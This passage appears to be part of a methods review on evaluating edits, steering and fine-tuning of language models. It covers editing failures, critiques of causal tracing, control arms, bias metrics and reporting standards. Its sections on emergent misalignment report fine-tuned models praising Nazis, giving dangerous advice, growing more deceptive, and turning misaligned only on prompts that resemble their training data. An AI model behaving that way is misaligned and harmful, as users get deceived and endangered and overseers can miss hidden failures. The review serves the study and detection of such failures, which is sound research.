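*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) names the two ways an edit can fail. If an edit is meant to make Honda the producer of the iPad, under-editing means the model still answers "Apple", while over-editing means it also names Honda as the producer of the iPhone 11.

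An edit can fail to change the target fact (under-editing), change facts it should have left alone (over-editing), or do both. Under-editing alone is a null result, at least on what the benchmark measures. Over-editing alone is a side effect of a successful edit. An edit that does both is off-target.

To reduce under-editing, Baghel and colleagues repeated the editing procedure until the weights produced nearly the result the method aimed for. The table shows results for batches of 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL. A prompt passes only if the required answer is the most likely next token. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

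| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PMET, 1 pass** | 21.7 | 3.0 | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| **PMET, 10 passes** | 99.3 | 24.7 | 75.3 | 47.0 |
| **MEMIT, 1 pass** | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 | 42.7 |
| **MEMIT, 4 passes** | 99.7 | 35.7 | 68.7 | 56.7 |

With PMET, repeating the edit cut under-editing from 78 per cent of edits to less than 1 per cent, but increased over-editing from 8 per cent of neighbours to 25 per cent. The first pass looked very specific largely because most of its edits had failed.

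The second remedy reduces over-editing by including one neighbouring fact in the optimisation, which then also favours preserving the model's association between the iPhone and Apple. For MEMIT on a different set of 739 edits, this raised specificity from 52 to 86 per cent and lowered generalisation from 38 to 36 per cent. The test neighbours share a relation and an answer with the neighbour used in the optimisation, so other kinds of side effect may not have improved.

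Baghel and colleagues summarise these gains as up to 38 points less under-editing and 6 points less over-editing, but those figures are changes in the harmonic mean. The largest gains were about 78 points in efficacy and 34 points in specificity.

How much under-editing or over-editing a study finds also depends on how it defines success. Under a lenient rule, where the required answer only has to be more likely than its rival, PMET's first pass has an efficacy of 57 per cent, instead of 22 under the strict rule, and no over-editing. The lenient rule can also hide a collapse. A second pass of MEMIT on Llama-2-7B raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 42 to about 9,400. The harmonic mean fell from 51 to 9 under the strict rule but only from 84 to 75 under the lenient one.

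### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with causal tracing, a form of mediation analysis that has three steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt about a fact. For the city of the Space Needle, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add noise to the tokens that name the subject. The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activation at one token and layer, or at a few neighbouring layers. The probability that returns is the tracing effect.

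The effect of feed-forward layers, averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, was strongest in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Edits at that token also generalised best in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. If it does, a fact with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

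These figures alone could exaggerate the failure of tracing. ROME achieved at least 96 per cent of the maximum possible change on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict. The poor results at the last layer probably account for most of the variance that the choice of layer explained.

But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

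An edit at one layer may be able to override information that the model stores at others. If so, a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Tracing may still help with other choices, such as which token to edit.

#### Later work

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes follow-up work that confirmed the result on more models, and proposes choosing layers by their gradients instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the traced location can depend on the prompt's wording. With three different prompts about the Eiffel Tower, tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20.

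Some later results are more favourable to using tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between tracing effects and edit success across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. It was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on a fine-grained generalisation test, compared with 70.9 for always editing the last three layers, but scored lower on specificity, at 17.4 compared with 19.8.

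These findings don't necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing can identify layers that work well on average in a particular model without predicting which layer is best for a particular fact. Some researchers still use tracing to find layers that work well on average. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects a range of six layers for each model. A more direct test is to try the edit at several layers and score efficacy, paraphrases and neighbours at each.

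### Edited moral judgements

Facts are convenient for these measures because, as *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out, a factual edit has a clear unit to change and a definite target answer. It is also usually clear which other answers should stay the same. For example, editing a model's answer about Darrieux's mother tongue should not change its answer about Montesquieu's.

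In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied the same approach to moral judgements. Their dataset has over 1,200 edits, such as replacing "dishonesty" with "creativity" as what cheating on an exam shows. They tested five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, using paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts for each edit.

The usual specificity metric gave every method the same score, so Ripa and Davies replaced it with the average change in the probability of the judgement on neighbouring prompts. This was also close to zero, at 0.0004 for ROME and at most 0.0027 for any method. They warn that their prompts and metric were limited. One likely reason for the small values is that many words can complete a moral judgement. If "dishonesty" had a probability of only 0.002 on a neighbouring prompt, an edit that removed it completely would lower its probability by only 0.002.

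Even with a better metric, researchers would have to decide which judgements ought to stay the same. If an edit leads a model to rate cheating on an exam as creative, it would be consistent for the model to rate plagiarism that way too. The change to plagiarism would count as generalisation if the edit was meant to change a general principle, but as spillover if it was meant to change only the judgement about cheating.

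Some paraphrases used to test an edit may change the meaning of the original prompt. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new judgement on 79 per cent of prompts that reworded the verb but on only 27 per cent of those that reworded the action. Ripa and Davies explain that ROME ties the edit to the original description of the action, which the second kind of prompt no longer contains. But one of their example paraphrases for cheating is "bending the rules during an exam", which many people would consider a different and less serious act, so it may be reasonable for the model to judge it differently.

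The old and new judgements can also both be true. Another edit changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination", but a confession can demonstrate both, so making the second word more likely doesn't show that the model has given up the first judgement. This is less of a problem when an edit changes a person's mother tongue from French to English, because people usually have only one.

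Before editing, an evaluator can ask several people which related judgements should change along with the target and which should not. Prompts on which they agree can then count towards generalisation or specificity, and those on which they disagree need a separate score.

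## Control arms for fine-tuning

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base shows that behaviour changed, but not which part of the training changed it. Suppose a team trains a model on 500 medical questions with short answers, and the model then refuses fewer harmful requests. The cause could be the short answers, the medical questions, or the effect of further training on any data. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

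To test whether the training targets (the answers a model learns to give) caused a change in behaviour, researchers train a second model from the same base, with the same prompts, settings and number of examples, and change only the targets. They call each version an arm. If the two arms differ by more than repeated runs of the same training do, the targets caused the difference.

### Style training and its controls

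In Han's Korean study, style training shortened a model's answers and removed nearly all their bullet points. Han also measured behaviours that the training wasn't meant to change, including social bias, which was tested with the Korean benchmark KoBBQ. Its ambiguous items ask a question about people that the text doesn't answer, so the right response is "unknown". The base model's answer rate, the share of these items on which it picked someone anyway, was 18.59 per cent.

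Han compared ten arms on the same 8,139 ambiguous items: the base model and three runs each of three kinds of training. All nine training runs used the same 519 prompts and the same settings. The table shows how each kind of training changed the answer rate, in percentage points.

| Arm | Training targets | Change in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Style** | Short answers in a plainer style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
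| **Length-matched** | Original answers, cut to the length of the style targets | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| **Neutral** | Original answers in full | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |

Comparing the style arm only with the base gives a rise of 0.82 points, which understates the effect of the style targets. Training on these prompts with ordinary answers lowered the rate in the neutral arm, so the style targets made a difference of 2.34 points. The ordinary answers came from the base model itself, so even training a model on its own kind of text can change its behaviour.

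KoBBQ generates its items from templates, so they are not independent. When Han resampled the 264 templates instead of the items, the 95 per cent intervals for the second and third style runs included zero (−0.51 to 1.44 and −0.42 to 1.86). The interval for the difference between the style and neutral arms excluded zero (1.18 to 3.60 points), and every style run differed from every neutral run. The study therefore gives good evidence that the targets matter, but weaker evidence that style training raises the answer rate above the base model's.

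With three runs per arm, an exact permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three separate the runs completely. Han's result was exactly 0.10. A fourth run per arm would have lowered the limit to 2/70, or about 0.03.

#### Controls that changed too much

The style targets are both shorter than the originals and written differently. Han built the length-matched arm to separate these two features and decided in advance how to interpret the result. A result within the range of the style runs would point to length, and one within the range of the neutral runs would point to the rewriting. The result fell between the two ranges, so it is still unclear which feature is responsible.

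The length-matched arm also had two problems. Cutting an answer short removes the end, where the model tends to qualify what it has said. The share of targets with a hedge fell from 51.5 to 23.5 per cent, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7 to 8.7 per cent. The trained models still wrote answers of about 1,300 characters, so the arm didn't test the effect of writing short answers.

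Han then trained a fourth kind of arm on short answers that kept their hedges. Its three runs changed the answer rate by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points, which is too much variation to support any conclusion. A control arm therefore needs repeated runs and its own check that it changed only the intended feature.

All arms also need to run on the same serving setup. Compressing one trained model to a 4-bit format raised its answer rate by 3.11 points (1.70 to 4.83), more than any of the style runs did. Comparing a compressed fine-tuned model with an uncompressed base could therefore show a large effect that the training didn't cause. To avoid this, Han re-tested the base on the same setup as the other arms.

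### More stereotyped answers with the same share

A rise in the answer rate also changes how many stereotyped answers users see. If A is the answer rate and L is the share of answers that are stereotyped, the rate of stereotyped answers over all questions is

S = A × L

Here is an invented example with 1,000 ambiguous questions.

| | Questions answered | Share stereotyped | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
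| **Before training** | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| **After training** | 250 | 80% | 200 |

Stereotyped answers rise from 16 to 20 per cent of all questions, although the share is the same. The change in S can be divided into two parts:

ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL

L₀ is the share before training and A₁ is the answer rate after it. In the example, the change in the answer rate contributes 0.80 × 5 = 4 points, and the change in the share contributes nothing.

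This formula holds for any two models by simple algebra, but the size of each part has to be measured. In the first style run, stereotyped answers rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from answering more often. Across all 17 of Han's comparisons between trained models and the base, the change in the share contributed at most 0.45 points, while the change in the answer rate contributed between −13.42 and +1.47 points.

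#### Why the shares aren't comparable

Training changed which questions the model answers, so the two shares come from different sets of questions. The overall share can therefore stay the same even if the model's preference for stereotypes has changed. Suppose that after training, the model gives stereotyped answers to 180 of the original 200 questions, up from 160, and to 20 of the 50 new ones. The overall share is still 80 per cent (200 out of 250), but the share on the original questions has risen from 80 to 90 per cent.

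The share can also rise when a model improves. Han trained the style model further to make it more willing to answer "unknown". The number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, but their share of all answers other than "unknown" rose from 86 to 93 per cent. The model had not become more prejudiced, since 517 of the 535 answers were already stereotyped before this training. The share rose because the non-stereotyped answers fell by a larger proportion, from 223 to 40.

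Both models answered only about 35 per cent of the questions that either one answered. An evaluator should therefore count stereotyped answers, other answers and "unknown" over the same full list of questions, as with the undecided answers in the context-grounding study. These counts show what users will encounter, but not what the model would have said if it had answered every question.

### Warnings lost from shorter answers

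Han also tested how often the model volunteered required warnings about investments, such as the risk of losing the money invested. Style training reduced the rate by about 22 percentage points. Han couldn't verify which model had answered in these tests, so the figures are provisional.

Shorter answers have less room for warnings. Han first tried to adjust for length statistically, but the training itself affects answer length, so adjusting for it can remove part of the training's effect or bias what remains. Han then told each model how long its answers should be and compared the models at the same assigned length. The table shows the style model's warning rate minus the base model's, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals. Two automatic detectors searched the answers for warnings, a strict one that required close to the standard wording and a looser one.

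| Assigned length | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| **100 characters** | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) |
| **200 characters** | +0.7 (−1.6 to 2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) |
| **400 characters** | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
| **800 characters** | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

Assigning the length removed at least three-quarters of the original gap. A short length limit is therefore enough to produce most of the loss, although style training may have caused it in a different way. At 100 and 200 characters, both models may also have given too few warnings to differ much.

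A developer could keep the short style and still train the model to include warnings. Han trained another version on answers that contained them, and its warning rate was 60 to 82 points above the base model's at every assigned length. When told to write 800 characters, it wrote a median of 620, compared with the base model's 1,062.

#### Detectors that disagree more on some models

Both detectors measured a fall of about 22 points, but they agreed much more on some models than on others. Han calculated the share of the loose detector's findings that the strict one also found. That share was 0.44 for the style model, 0.68 for the base model, 0.95 for a model prompted to give warnings and 0.99 for the one trained to give them.

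The measured relative loss therefore depends on the detector. Out of 456 possible warnings, the strict detector found 126 from the base model and 28 from the style model, a fall of 78 per cent. The loose detector found 166 and 64, a fall of 61 per cent.

At least one detector's error rate must depend on which model wrote the text, so checking a detector requires human ratings of answers from every arm, not just the base model.

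### Side effects that depend on earlier training

A side effect can also come from an interaction between two rounds of training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model to show one behaviour can bring out another. They first trained models on documents about an invented character with two behaviours. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers showing only one of the behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style.

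The table shows how often the other behaviour appeared, across three characters and two models.

| | No training on one behaviour | Training on one behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **No documents** | 0% | 0% |
| **Documents** | 0% | 23–93% |

The arm without the documents shows that the rubber-duck answers don't cause the side effect in an ordinary model. The model in that arm did learn the rubber-duck style, so the side effect isn't missing because the training failed. Without this arm, a developer who received the document-trained model and compared it before and after the rubber-duck training would blame the rubber-duck answers for the side effect.

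Hahm and colleagues also tested whether any further training would bring out the second behaviour. They used the same instructions to write the questions but changed the style of the answers, for example to that of a classroom teacher or Mickey Mouse. The models learned these styles, but the second behaviour appeared in 0 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after the original training on the same model.

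This control is weaker for the character that prefers owls and acacia trees. Its documents include the claim that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. The model may have been following that claim when training on eagles or cats failed to produce a preference for acacias. Ducky's documents contain no such claim, so its rates of 0 and 4 per cent are better evidence.

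#### The steering comparison and its positive control

Hahm and colleagues found the same link with steering. When they added a vector for the first behaviour to the document-trained models, the second behaviour appeared in up to 60, 90 and 70 per cent of answers for the three characters. These rates probably overstate the typical effect, because they are the highest across all layers and steering strengths, and each setting had only ten answers.

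Without the document training, the rate was zero at every layer and strength tested. As a positive control, the researchers steered the document-trained model directly towards the second behaviour, and the same judge detected that behaviour in the model's answers to the same questions.

The document-trained models showed neither behaviour, and their scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most about two points. A panel would probably have put the document training in the null cell, even though it had changed how the model would respond to later training. A prompt can sometimes reveal such a change with less work than another training run. When the researchers told the document-trained model to talk like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45 per cent of answers, but the original model never did.

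### Control datasets for emergent misalignment

Matched arms are especially important in research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known example, researchers trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained neither.

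Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets from the original 2025 experiment.

| Dataset | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Insecure** | Ordinary programming tasks | Insecure code |
| **Secure** | Ordinary programming tasks | Secure code |
| **Educational** | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code |

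Models trained on either control dataset did not become broadly misaligned. The secure dataset tests whether training on code is enough to cause broad misalignment. The educational dataset tests whether insecure code causes it whatever the user asked for, so it keeps the answers and changes the requests, the reverse of the usual design.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the first kind of control beyond programming. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 user questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that benign versions of such datasets don't produce comparable misalignment.

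Domingues and colleagues made this comparison on a larger scale. They trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and a benign control for each, then tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour. To avoid counting the trained task itself, they removed test questions on the same subjects as the training data. They report each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

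If a model was deceptive in 60 per cent of answers before training and 80 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.5. The table shows some of the average results.

| Behaviour | Harmful answers | Benign answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Deception** | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| **Hallucination** | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| **Discrimination** | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| **Sycophancy** | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| **All eight behaviours** | 0.233 | −0.023 |

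Benign training barely changed most behaviours, so the harmful answers account for nearly all of the increase. But benign training on the same prompts made the models less deceptive, so comparing only with the base model understates the harmful answers' effect on deception, as in the Korean study.

#### What a narrow test would miss

One of the datasets contains wrong answers to mathematics questions. Training on it lowered accuracy on school-level mathematics by an average of 22.6 points across the eight models, while scores for science knowledge and following instructions changed by less than a point. Deception also rose, with a Δ of 0.31. An evaluator who ran only the mathematics, science and instruction-following tests would miss this and conclude that the training had damaged little besides the models' mathematics.

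Even a broad test can miss such a change. Earlier studies usually asked eight open-ended questions and reported the share of misaligned answers. That share was 0.00 both for models trained on wrong mathematics and for models trained on insecure code, although the insecure-code models showed more discrimination (Δ = 0.18). The share is still useful for comparing the overall size of the effect, since it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of the eight behaviours.

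The narrow test is still necessary, because without it a failure to learn can be mistaken for resistance to misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found almost no misalignment in Qwen3.8-27B, with an average Δ of 0.001. But when they trained it directly to hallucinate or flatter the user, those behaviours didn't increase either (0.000 and −0.001). These two checks used only 23 and 71 questions, but most of the other models showed large increases on them. Qwen apparently hadn't learned the trained behaviour, so its result is weak evidence about whether that behaviour would have spread.

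The training method may explain this. Domingues and colleagues used small add-on weights that changed the model's attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Han trained the same base model with add-ons throughout the network and changed its writing style almost completely. This result fits the explanation, but the training data and learning rate also differed.

#### Matching the format and the examples

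A benign dataset on the same subject as the harmful one isn't always a close enough match. The secure-code dataset was the only control in the study by Domingues and colleagues that didn't reuse the harmful dataset's prompts. When they trained Ministral-3-14B on it, the average Δ was 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Some of that model's misalignment after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code in general.

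The format of the examples matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presented the same content as either advice or code. For example, it turned a wrong answer about donating blood into a function that returns the wrong result. The code format produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average, so comparing harmful advice with harmless code would mix the effect of the content with the effect of the format.

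*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar difference. Training on human-written documents about villains and domination didn't cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers a language model wrote from the same content did. The two datasets differ in both format and authorship, so telling which matters would require a third arm with questions and answers written by people.

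Using the same number of examples isn't enough either. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, one selection of 5 per cent of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while another of the same size produced only 20 per cent. If two arms use small samples, the evaluator should pair their prompts and repeat the comparison with several samples.

#### Controls that look clean

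A control arm can also appear unaffected because the test questions are too far from its training data. Li and colleagues found that models behaved more harmfully on prompts that were closer to their training data, as measured by the distance between the base model's activations. The average rank correlation between this distance and harmful behaviour was −0.73.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this on the educational dataset from the original experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers added phrases such as "I'm preparing materials for my class", the rate rose to 7.1 per cent. With the same wording, the rate stayed close to zero in models trained on secure code, so the added phrases alone don't explain the rise. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

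In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. An evaluator should therefore test every arm, including the controls, on both ordinary questions and versions that resemble the training data.

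## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

An evaluator should run the checks in a fixed order, because each result makes sense only if the earlier checks have passed. The evaluator can work through five questions.

1. **Did the intervention reach the model?** If not, the scores describe the original model. The evaluator should fix the fault and start again, without drawing any conclusion about the intervention.
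2. **Is the output still fit to score?** If the text is garbled, or the judge can't rate a large share of it, the verdict is undetermined until the evaluator has tried a weaker setting.
3. **Did the target change?** It stayed the same for practical purposes if it passes the equivalence test, and it moved if the whole 90 per cent interval lies beyond the margin on one side. Anything else is unresolved. With a margin of ±3 points, an interval from +1 to +5 shows a real rise but doesn't show that the rise is large enough to matter.
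4. **Did any behaviour on the panel change?** The same rule applies to each behaviour, and one clear change is enough to rule out a null result.
5. **Was the change larger than the one the controls caused?** If random directions of equal strength do the same, the change is still real and stays in the verdict, but the evaluator can't credit it to the intervention's intended content.

Questions 3 and 4 determine the verdict. If the target stayed the same, the verdict is null, off-target or undetermined, depending on the panel. If the target moved as intended, the panel shows whether the success was specific. The verdict is unresolved if the target is unresolved.

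Only claims about how an intervention works need a mediation test. None of these verdicts needs one, nor does the claim that a vector has a larger effect than random directions.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims about the internal workings of models, taken from 50 papers, and found that about half were worded so that they could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions.

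### Unchanged or unresolved

Evaluators should expect many undetermined results. Singh applied an equivalence margin of ±2 points to public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 69 per cent of the comparisons for older community releases and 78 per cent of those for one vendor's newer releases, the data showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

A small estimate can make an inconclusive result look null. In a replication on a Mistral model, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) estimated a change of only −0.08 standard deviations. The data could rule out only changes of about 0.43 or more, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects model judges, used three judges from one vendor and reported no effect on factuality. With 24 judges, only four estimates were small enough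 to count as negligible, and the paper withdrew its earlier conclusion.

A margin can also be so wide that almost anything passes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested whether different safety checks on AI agents fail independently. The researchers decided in advance to reject one of their margins if two checks known to fail together passed the test. Those checks passed, so the researchers did not claim independence. An evaluator can test a margin for steering the same way, by applying it to a vector known to work.

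### Three interventions with the same headline gain

In an invented example, a team tests three steering vectors meant to make a model correct mistaken users. Before testing, the team fixed a margin of ±3 percentage points for every behaviour. Each vector raises the share of mistaken users who get the right answer by one point. All three vectors passed the delivery checks and left the text readable.

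A reader should be given a table like this one, which shows changes in percentage points with 90 per cent intervals.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken users given the right answer (target)** | +1 (0 to +2) | +1 (0 to +2) | +1 (−6 to +8) |
| **Target questions** | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| **Target answers that improved / got worse** | 110 / 90 | 115 / 95 | 10 / 9 |
| **The same with a random direction** | 104 / 97 | 106 / 99 | 8 / 9 |
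| **Agreeing with correct users** | −1 (−2 to 0) | −9 (−12 to −6) | −1 (−5 to +3) |
| **The same with a random direction** | −1 (−2 to +1) | −1 (−2 to +1) | −1 (−4 to +2) |
| **General knowledge** | 0 (−1 to +1) | 0 (−1 to +1) | 0 (−4 to +4) |
| **Refusing harmful requests** | 0 (−1 to +1) | +1 (0 to +2) | −1 (−4 to +2) |
| **Verdict** | Null on this panel | Off-target | Undetermined |

Vector A is null on this panel because every interval lies inside the margins. It also changed about as many individual answers as a random direction did, so there is no sign of large effects cancelling each other out. The team could reasonably try a higher strength or another layer.

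With vector B, the target behaviour also stayed within the margin, but the model now contradicts nine more of every hundred correct users. The random direction had no such effect, so general disturbance probably doesn't explain the change. The team should rebuild the vector instead of raising its strength.

Vector C could have lowered the target score by six points or raised it by eight, so the team needs more questions before changing anything. If about 19 per cent of the answers still change, the team would need roughly 1,800 questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if the true change in score is zero, and 2,900 if it is one point.

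### Freezing the settings before the final test

These intervals are valid only if the team chose each vector's layer and strength using other data. Otherwise, the team is likely to pick a setting that did well on those questions by luck. If 16 settings do nothing and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best estimate will be about 1.77 standard errors above zero on average. With a standard error of three points, that is an apparent gain of 5.3 points.

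*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this bias in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. By the end, scores on the questions used for selection exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. Comparing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about six points.

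Raj used a protocol that guards against this.

1. Build a vector at every layer from one set of examples.
2. On a second set, choose the layer where steering up and down has the largest combined effect on the behaviour, ignoring capabilities.
3. Keep that layer and choose the strength with the largest effect, among those that keep losses on three capability tests within a limit.
4. Freeze both choices and test them on new behavioural items and new capability questions. If a setting fails, record the failure and don't choose another.

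Raj applied this to 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. A frozen setting passed if the behaviour still moved as intended and the capability losses were still within the limit. The table excludes settings that used no steering.

| Limit on capability losses | Settings tested | Survived both tests |
|---|---|---|
| **1 point** | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| **3 points** | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| **5 points** | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

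The average behavioural gain was nearly the same on the new items (0.124) as on the selection data (0.125). Of the 24 settings that had met the one-point capability limit, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only nine met the limit again. Some of the rest may have met it the first time by luck. As Raj acknowledges, others may have failed only because the confidence intervals were too wide for such a strict limit.

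Even a setting that survives can damage abilities outside the protected set. Under the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a school-level mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each setting was tested on only 64 GSM8K questions, so just 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear fall individually. The models' perplexity on ordinary text also rose by an average of 6.6 per cent.

Success on two-option questions also did not guarantee the same effect in free text. Steering towards or away from sycophancy moved it in the intended direction, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale whether Raj steered towards it or away from it. A final test should therefore use the kind of output that users will see.

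Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method using the same English prompts they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may have made the results somewhat optimistic. Researchers who can't set aside a separate test set should at least disclose that.

### What to report and what to leave out

Singh's proposed standard for compressed models has five parts: a margin, a paired equivalence test, the number of results that changed, the sample size compared with the size required, and the result for every item. The usual report on the two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B would give only their accuracies, 74.28 and 73.70 per cent. A report that followed the standard would also show that 9.1 per cent of the results went from right to wrong and 8.5 per cent from wrong to right.

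A report of an intervention study should include more than this, because readers also have to know whether the intervention reached its target and what else it changed. The table shows what a full report should contain and what a team can cut.

| What to report | On a small budget |
|---|---|
| **Delivery checks and relative strength** | Keep |
| **Which data the team used to choose the settings** | Keep |
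| **Margins, and when the team fixed them** | Keep, but choose wider ones before testing |
| **Change in the target, its interval, and how many answers moved each way** | Keep |
| **Baseline, signed change and interval for every behaviour on the panel** | Keep behaviours close to the target, and name the others as untested |
| **Coherence of the text** | Read a sample of answers instead of scoring them all |
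| **Average and spread of the controls' effects** | Use fewer random directions, or drop them and make no claim about the vector's content |
| **A positive control** | Keep for a null result, drop for a clear success |
| **Agreement between the judge and people** | Check a small sample from every condition |
| **Results at several strengths** | Drop, and limit the verdict to the strength tested |
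| **A mediation test** | Drop unless the study claims a mechanism |
| **Every answer and its score** | Keep, since publishing them costs little and lets readers apply their own margins |

### When a full panel costs too much

Developers may object to the compute needed to measure dozens of behaviours for every intervention. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model and scored each one for all 67 behaviours. At the rates they report, that comes to roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model.

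However, that total covers a vector for nearly every behaviour. Testing one vector on the whole panel works out at about three GPU-hours for models of this size (4 to 12 billion parameters), and Ong and colleagues have released their scoring instructions for others to reuse. The objection is stronger for much larger models, for long tasks, and for teams that compare hundreds of settings.

Testing a smaller panel can still reveal many of the large side effects. The effects in that study followed only about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled data. When Ong and colleagues picked the five behaviours that usually changed most, 42 to 54 per cent of their picks were among the largest tenth of effects. Five behaviours can be enough to show that an intervention is off-target, but a null result on them is only weak evidence about the other 62.

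If a team can run only three checks, it should choose a delivery check, paired test items, and a confidence interval compared with a margin fixed in advance. In the invented example, the interval distinguishes C from A and B, and the paired items distinguish B from A. The delivery check shows whether A's flat score is due to the vector itself or to a bug. The delivery check takes a few model runs, the paired items at most double the number of target questions, and the interval needs no extra runs.

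Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show why the second half of a pair matters. They steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had accepted every inference as valid, even the inference from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". Steering raised its accuracy on invalid inferences from zero to 100 per cent with no apparent side effects, but they had switched the vector on only for those questions. When they applied it to 500 valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent. Making the label "contradiction" more likely gave the same accuracy as steering on other reasoning tests, so the vector had probably changed the model's preference for a label rather than its reasoning.

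Yuan and Vlachos write that every strength caused this damage, but they also report perfect accuracy on the full set of questions at three weaker settings. The failure is therefore clear only at the strength they chose.

These three checks can't detect a change in a distant behaviour, such as the fact-edited model's tendency to bring up Albania. A team that runs only these checks should report that the target and its paired behaviour stayed the same, without calling the intervention null.

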